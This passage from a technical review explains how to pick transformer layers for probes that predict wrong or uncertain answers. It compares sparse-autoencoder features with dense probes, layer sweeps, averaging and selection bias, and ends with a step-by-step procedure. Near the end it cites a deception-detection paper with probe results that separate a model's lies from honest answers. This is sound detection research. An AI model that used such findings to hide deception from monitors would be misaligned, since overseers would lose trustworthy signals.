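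Part of this gap probably comes from the choice of layer. The best probe layer in this model is 11 (the last, counting from 0), and the researchers write that layer 6 was the deepest one with a published SAE. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested pretrained SAEs at several depths of the same model, so others seem to exist. In the layer-by-layer results, the probe's AUROC is 0.704 halfway through the model and 0.772 at the end. If right and wrong answers were equally common and their probe scores followed normal curves with equal spread, an AUROC could be converted to a share of variance with

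$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad r^2 = \frac{d^2}{d^2+4}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.704 then corresponds to 13 per cent, so a comparison at the same layer would be roughly 6 against 13 per cent. The reported 35 per cent would need an AUROC of 0.85, more than the probe reaches at any layer of this model, so it may come from a different calculation.

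The comparison is also between a single SAE feature and a weighted combination of 768 coordinates. A classifier that combines several SAE features would make the comparison fairer. The researchers found that two to eight dimensions are enough for the best probe performance, but a signal in a few dimensions can still be split among many features of a large dictionary.

### Features that work on one dataset

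Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, compared how well SAE features and dense probes at the same layers predict whether a question is answerable, for example whether the accompanying passage contains the answer. They used SAEs at layers 20 and 31 of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, chose features using 2,000 questions from SQuAD, and tested them on four other kinds of question.

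At layer 31, the best single features reach an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, compared with 0.9 for a linear probe. The results on the other datasets are uneven:

- On another set of questions about short passages, a few features match the linear probe.
- On equations that may contain an unknown variable, both the probe and several features do well.
- On questions about the age of real or invented celebrities, some features do well but the probe does badly.
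- On yes/no questions, the features do badly.

Combining several features improves accuracy on SQuAD but doesn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets. Dense probes also transfer unreliably, and their accuracy on new datasets varies considerably with the sample of SQuAD questions used for training. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA reach an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets together raises this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models.

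The features chosen on SQuAD generally do worse at layer 20 than at layer 31, partly because of how Heindrich and colleagues searched for them. When they searched on each dataset separately, they found good features at layer 20 for the equations, the celebrities and the yes/no questions, which the search on SQuAD had not picked. The difference between the layers therefore doesn't by itself show that the model represents answerability late.

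### Which layers have a dictionary

A study that relies on published SAEs can only compare the layers those SAEs cover. With SAEs at layers 20 and 31, researchers can say which of the two works better, but the best layer could be one they didn't test, such as 12 or 26. With one SAE, as in the GPT-2 analysis or Ferrando and colleagues' search for error features in Gemma 2B, they can't compare layers at all. The rivalry study is much less limited because it covers 13 layers, and skipping every second layer would usually misplace a broad peak by only one layer.

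Dense probes can help to separate the effect of the dictionary from that of the model, because researchers can train them at every layer. Suppose that SAE features and dense probes, trained on the same labels and token position, give these AUROC values:

| | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Dense probe, case 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Dense probe, case 2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

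If a dense probe performs equally well at both layers, the rise in the SAE results probably comes from the SAEs or the choice of features. If the dense probe improves by the same amount as the SAE results, the signal itself has become easier to read. Probing the remaining layers would also show whether the best layer has no published SAE.

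## Which layer should be probed?

No layer number or fixed fraction of the depth works for every model and label. For predicting whether an answer will be right, layers between half and three quarters of the depth are a sensible place to start. In the most detailed comparison so far, probing a badly chosen layer loses up to 0.065 in AUROC, while combining several good layers gains only 0.007. Researchers with labelled data can find a good layer by testing all of them, as long as they choose the layer and report results on separate data.

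### A sweep of 40 layers

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, built a detector that marks the uncertain claims within a long answer. Their main model is Qwen3-14B, whose 40 layers they number from 0 to 39. To label a claim, they sampled 20 more answers to the same prompt and had another language model judge whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The label is the share of contradictions among the answers that take a position:

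$$u = \frac{n_{\text{con}}}{n_{\text{sup}} + n_{\text{con}}}$$

If 12 answers support a claim, 4 contradict it and 4 don't mention it, u is 0.25. Claims with u of at least 0.5 count as uncertain. The label therefore measures disagreement between samples, not error. Human annotators checked 2,000 claims and found that 22 per cent of the uncertain ones were correct.

To choose layers, the researchers trained a small neural network on the hidden states of one or more layers:

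| Layers read | AUROC | Difference from layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| One of layers 0–10 | 0.832–0.862 | −0.065 to −0.035 |
| One of layers 20–26 | 0.893–0.897 | −0.004 to 0 |
| Layer 24 (best) | 0.897 | 0 |
| One of layers 35–39 | 0.870–0.882 | −0.027 to −0.015 |
| Average of 19, 29 and 39 | 0.899 | +0.002 |
| Average of 22, 24 and 26 | 0.904 | +0.007 |
| Average of 20 to 26 | 0.904 | +0.007 |

Performance varies very little near the peak. When Zhang and colleagues retrained their full detector with five random seeds, its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.007. If the small networks vary by a similar amount, chance could explain the ranking of layers 20 to 26, and perhaps the gain from averaging. The drops in performance toward the first and last layers are larger and more credible.

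Even on the worst early layer, a probe achieves 84 per cent of the best layer's improvement over guessing. It may be responding to the words of the claim, since dates and rare names probably vary more between samples than common facts do. Probes on deeper layers do somewhat better, but a probe on almost any layer gets much of the score.

The peak, at about 0.6 of the depth, is also earlier than most of the peaks Yin and colleagues found for semantic entropy, although both labels measure disagreement between sampled answers. This may be because a probe on a claim the model has already written can't rely on how strongly one upcoming answer token dominates.

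### Does the best depth carry over to other models?

Zhang and colleagues write that the best zone shifts in proportion to a model's depth. The layers they used in five models fit this only loosely:

| Model | Number of layers | Layers used | Depth of the middle one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 12, 14, 16 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 18, 20, 22 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 22, 24, 26 | 0.60 |
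| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22, 24, 26 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 30, 34, 38 | 0.71 |

The two models with 36 layers belong to the same architecture family, yet their chosen layers are four apart. Some of this difference may be noise, because the search also varied settings such as the detector's size and learning rate. But applying the fraction 0.60 from Qwen3-14B to Mistral-7B would give layer 19, three layers above the highest one used for that model.

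Researchers can also fix several depths in advance. *PARALLAX* (2026) reads Llama-3.3-70B at 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85 of its depth (layers 48, 56, 64 and 68). This makes it harder to pick a layer that did well by luck, but the same fractions would miss all three layers used in Mistral-7B.

### Why the last layer is often not the best

Middle layers also do well on tasks unrelated to uncertainty. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the hidden states of every layer as text embeddings, which are vectors for sorting and comparing texts, on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2 to 16 per cent on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. The pattern held for Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which doesn't use attention.

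They propose two reasons. The last layer can become too specialised in the training task, which for most of these models is predicting the next token. And the middle layers may strike a better balance between keeping useful information and discarding detail. To measure how much a layer compresses its input, Skean and colleagues put the hidden states of a prompt's tokens into the rows of a matrix Z and compute the eigenvalues λ of ZZᵀ. With p_i as the share of eigenvalue i in their sum, the entropy is

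$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If four directions have equal shares, the entropy S is 1.39. If one has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, S is 0.17, so the hidden states lie almost along a single line. In models trained to predict the next token, S drops markedly in the middle layers. It changes less in BERT, which learns to fill in missing words.

This account fits the good results from middle layers, but it doesn't predict the best layer for a particular label. Compression can remove either noise or detail that a probe needs, and the entropy is the same in both cases. Kazei's probe for refusals, for example, works best at the last layer. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief* (2025) combines hidden states from a range of layers to estimate confidence on grade-school maths problems, and the last few layers gave the best results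 in both Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

### Averaging over layers

A researcher can avoid choosing one layer by training a probe at every layer and averaging the probes' scores. *HalluTracer* (2026) compares this average with the single layer that looks best on the training data. The average has the higher AUROC on held-out questions in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.006 to 0.052. The average does better whether the selected layer stays the same or changes when the training data change.

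Averaging helps because the probes' errors are not perfectly correlated. Suppose that 32 probes each have an AUROC of 0.70 and the noise in any two probes' scores has a correlation of 0.8. Averaging the scores of all 32 reduces the standard deviation of the noise by 10 per cent, which raises the AUROC to 0.72.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that the signal for wrong answers spans a continuous band of layers in three models of about 7 billion parameters. LayerMix, their method for combining layers, matches the best single layer without requiring that layer to be identified in advance. They also found little reason to use a complicated probe, since the hidden states of wrong answers are mostly shifted along one direction and a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights did as well as or better than twelve alternatives. These results come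 from paired examples, a more controlled setting than a mixture of unrelated questions.

Using more layers doesn't help every method. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) measures disagreement between layers and uses it to make a model's answers more truthful. The measure works best when computed over layers 10 to 21 and worst over all layers. A likely explanation is that the first and last layers change the hidden state a lot for reasons unrelated to truth, and the measure includes those changes, whereas a trained probe can ignore them.

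### Raw hidden states and compressed features

Studies of new probes often change many design choices at once, and the layer is only one of them. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied these choices separately in *From Signals to Transfer*. They computed 19 kinds of feature for the same answers, including hidden states, output probabilities, attention weights and combinations of these, and trained a linear probe to predict correctness from each kind. They compared the results across seven datasets and five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

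When the training and test questions come from the same dataset, simple features do consistently well and are hard to beat. These include raw hidden states, either from the last token or averaged over tokens, and plain summaries of attention. Concatenating the hidden states of all layers doesn't reliably improve on them. Useful probes need only about 128 to 256 labelled examples, and more complex probes help little when the features are already good.

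The ranking changes when a probe trained on one dataset is tested on another. All features lose accuracy, especially between different types of task, and raw hidden states and attention lose much of their lead. Some compressed features, such as the probabilities of the top few tokens, lose less accuracy. Srey and colleagues suggest that raw hidden states contain cues specific to the training task. A probe with thousands of weights can learn these cues, and more complex probes generally transfer even worse.

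The prompt also affects how well probes work. On two multiple-choice datasets, the researchers asked models for an answer alone, an answer with a one-sentence explanation, or longer reasoning. One-sentence explanations generally gave the weakest probes, although they didn't make the models less accurate. With longer reasoning, the probes partly recovered and occasionally did as well as or better than with direct answers. A layer chosen for direct answers may therefore need to be checked again if the model also explains its answers.

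A probe's measured performance also depends on how the answers are marked. On three question-answering datasets, probes trained on a language model's judgements had a higher AUROC than probes trained on labels from word overlap or from an automatic measure of factual agreement. Some of this advantage may come from matching training and test labels, because the study also uses that language model as its default marker. Still, word overlap can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong, and a probe trained on such mistakes will partly learn to predict wording.

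### Differences between layers as features

Instead of reading one layer, a detector can use the differences between layers. Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, do this in four steps:

1. At a chosen token, they apply the softmax function to the coordinates of each layer's hidden state, which turns it into positive numbers that add up to 1.
2. For every pair of layers i and j, they compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of numbers.
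3. They put the results into a square table with one row and one column per layer.
4. A classifier made of many small decision trees predicts from this table whether the answer is right.

The divergence is

$$D(p_i \,\|\, p_j) = \sum_k p_{i,k}\ln\frac{p_{i,k}}{p_{j,k}}$$

The KL divergence between (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is 0.085 in one direction and 0.092 in the other. The softmax here runs over the coordinates of the hidden state, so these values are not predictions over tokens, as they would be under the logit lens. Comparing every layer with every layer in a 32-layer model gives 1,024 numbers per token, while a single hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates.

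The comparison with a linear probe uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high if the answers a detector ranks as most likely to be wrong really are wrong. The table gives the advantage of the layer-difference method in percentage points:

| Model | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.80 | +2.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.37 | +0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.72 | +1.35 |

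This matches Srey and colleagues' finding that compressed features do slightly worse on familiar data and better on new data. But the two methods also use different classifiers. Running the decision trees on raw hidden states, or a linear probe on the table of differences, would separate the effect of the features from that of the classifier.

Badash and colleagues also report better-calibrated probabilities, but one of their tests casts doubt on how useful these are. When they trained on the original Qwen3-14B and tested on a version compressed to 4-bit weights, the calibration score (1 minus the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) averaged 0.37 for their method and 0.32 for the probe. Predicting 0.5 for every answer would score 0.75. Unless the scores are mislabelled, neither method gives usable probabilities in that test, though both still rank answers reasonably well.

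*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) treats the sequence of hidden states as a path through the layers, in nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each of its features describes a simple geometric property of the path, such as where a layer contradicts the running state or where the path drifts away from its endpoint. The paper uses the probe's weights to identify the layers that commit to an answer too early. Such weights are only a rough guide to location when features overlap, as they did for van Dijk's attention heads.

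### A search over four kinds of signal

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) searched more broadly in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*. Their detector, BEATRICE, can use four kinds of signal from Qwen3.5-9B: the hidden states of one layer, token probabilities, the updates that attention and MLPs add at every layer, and attention weights. They trained an encoder for each of the 15 possible combinations of these signals, then added encoders to the final detector one by one as long as the validation score improved. They also used validation data to choose layer 17 for the hidden states.

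Three datasets that require several steps of reasoning supplied the training questions, and three simpler ones served only as tests. Without a passage in the prompt, the results were:

| Test questions | Hidden states only, AUROC | All selected signals, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same datasets as in training | 0.834 | 0.839 |
| PopQA | 0.917 | 0.924 |
| Natural Questions | 0.795 | 0.814 |
| TriviaQA | 0.859 | 0.874 |

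Hidden states contribute most of the detection performance, and the other signals help more on new datasets. Liu, Tang and Tung also argue that the signals complement each other because the weaker ones correct a third to a half of the hidden-state detector's errors. That figure is weak evidence, since a coin toss would also get about half of those cases right, and the gains in the table are better evidence.

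The search found the usable signal mainly in the answer tokens, even when the prompt included retrieved passages. Reading only the last prompt token may therefore reduce performance more than choosing a slightly worse layer. An older method that applies a classifier to hidden states scored 0.795 on the familiar datasets, 0.039 below the version of BEATRICE that uses only hidden states. That gap is much larger than the 0.005 BEATRICE gained by adding its other signals, though the two methods differ in more than the tokens they read.

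### The best of 32 equally good layers

Testing every layer and reporting the highest score makes a probe look better than it is. Suppose that a model has 32 layers and that the true AUROC is exactly 0.70 at each of them. A test on a limited number of answers gives slightly different values, and the researcher reports the highest. The table simulates this choice by calculating the average result over many repetitions, assuming normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.8 between any two layers:

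| Test answers | Standard error at one layer | Average score of the "best" layer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 right, 50 wrong | 0.052 | 0.748 |
| 100 right, 100 wrong | 0.037 | 0.734 |
| 250 right, 250 wrong | 0.023 | 0.722 |
| 1,000 right, 1,000 wrong | 0.012 | 0.711 |

With 100 answers in total, the reported score is too high by almost 0.05, several times the gain from averaging layers in Qwen3-14B. The location of the "best" layer is also meaningless, because every layer is equally likely to score highest. Half of such experiments would place it in the first half of the model.

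Choosing the layer on one set of answers and measuring its AUROC on another removes the inflation, and the average reported score is then 0.70. The choice can still be poor if the first set is small. If one layer has a true AUROC of 0.72 and another 0.70, the better one is chosen about 73 per cent of the time when the first set has 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and over 99 per cent of the time when it has 1,000 of each.

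### A procedure for choosing

The following steps avoid most of the problems described so far:

1. **Fix the label and the token position.** Decide whether the probe should predict errors, disagreement between samples or a conflict with a passage, because these can have different best layers. For errors in finished answers, include the answer's tokens. State how the layers are numbered.
2. **Split the questions into three sets.** *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* uses 70 per cent for training, 10 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing. Keep all versions of a question in the same set.
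3. **Train the same simple probe at every layer.** Rescale the hidden states at each layer first, so that a penalty on large weights has a similar effect throughout.
4. **Choose on the validation set.** If several neighbouring layers score about the same, take one from the middle of that band or average their probes, since the exact maximum is mostly noise.
5. **Run the test once and report the whole curve.** Publish the scores of all layers with intervals, including an interval for the difference between the chosen layer and its rivals.
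6. **Compare the probe with cheaper predictors.** Use at least the output entropy and a classifier that sees only the question, since a probe may mainly detect the question's difficulty.
7. **Test on another dataset without changing anything.** Keep the layer, the probe and the threshold for flagging an answer.

Probing every layer takes little storage or compute. In a 32-layer model with 4,096 coordinates per layer, the hidden states for one token from each of 2,000 questions take up about half a gigabyte at two bytes per number. In the study of Qwen3-14B, extracting hidden states for 20,000 prompts took about half an hour on one graphics processor. Sampling the answers needed for the labels took about 40 hours of processor time, and judging them cost about $1,000.

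The intervals in step 5 should come from resampling questions. Each repetition draws a new set of test questions with replacement and recomputes the AUROC of every layer on that set. Because all layers are scored on the same questions each time, a thousand repetitions give an interval for the difference between any two layers, and also the share of repetitions in which each layer comes first. If a layer comes first in only 20 per cent of them, the results don't support calling it "the" uncertainty layer.

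The whole curve also shows isolated spikes, which the best layer's score alone would hide. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a paper on detecting deception, one direction separates lies from honest answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.910 at layer 40, but only 0.745 and 0.757 at layers 36 and 44, the nearest layers tested. Such a spike could be real, but it is worth checking because a signal that the residual stream carries from layer to layer would normally give a smoother curve.

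The comparison in step 6 works best as a test of whether the probe's score adds to the predictions available without it. It compares two models on the test set, one fitted using the output entropy and the question-only prediction, and the other using both of these plus the probe's score. Liu, Tang and Tung found that text-only classifiers come within a few points of BEATRICE on familiar datasets but fall well behind on the hardest new ones.

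Step 7 keeps the threshold fixed because AUROC measures only the ranking. In *The Geometry of Lies*, a probe at layer 36 ranks the lies in a new dataset almost perfectly (AUROC 0.967) but flags none of them. If the detector will be used on questions unlike those in its training data, the validation set should include some of them, because the layer that works best on familiar data may not transfer best.

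Researchers who can't compare layers, for example because they have too few labels, can average probes over the range from half to three quarters of the depth, where Cohen and colleagues found the most reliable layers for correctness. For a context-memory conflict, the range should start lower, at about 0.4 of the depth, because the best layers in Llama and Qwen are so far apart. Anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour should choose a layer by testing interventions at several, since the best layer for reading a signal can be far from the best one for changing it, as Kumaran and colleagues found for stated confidence.
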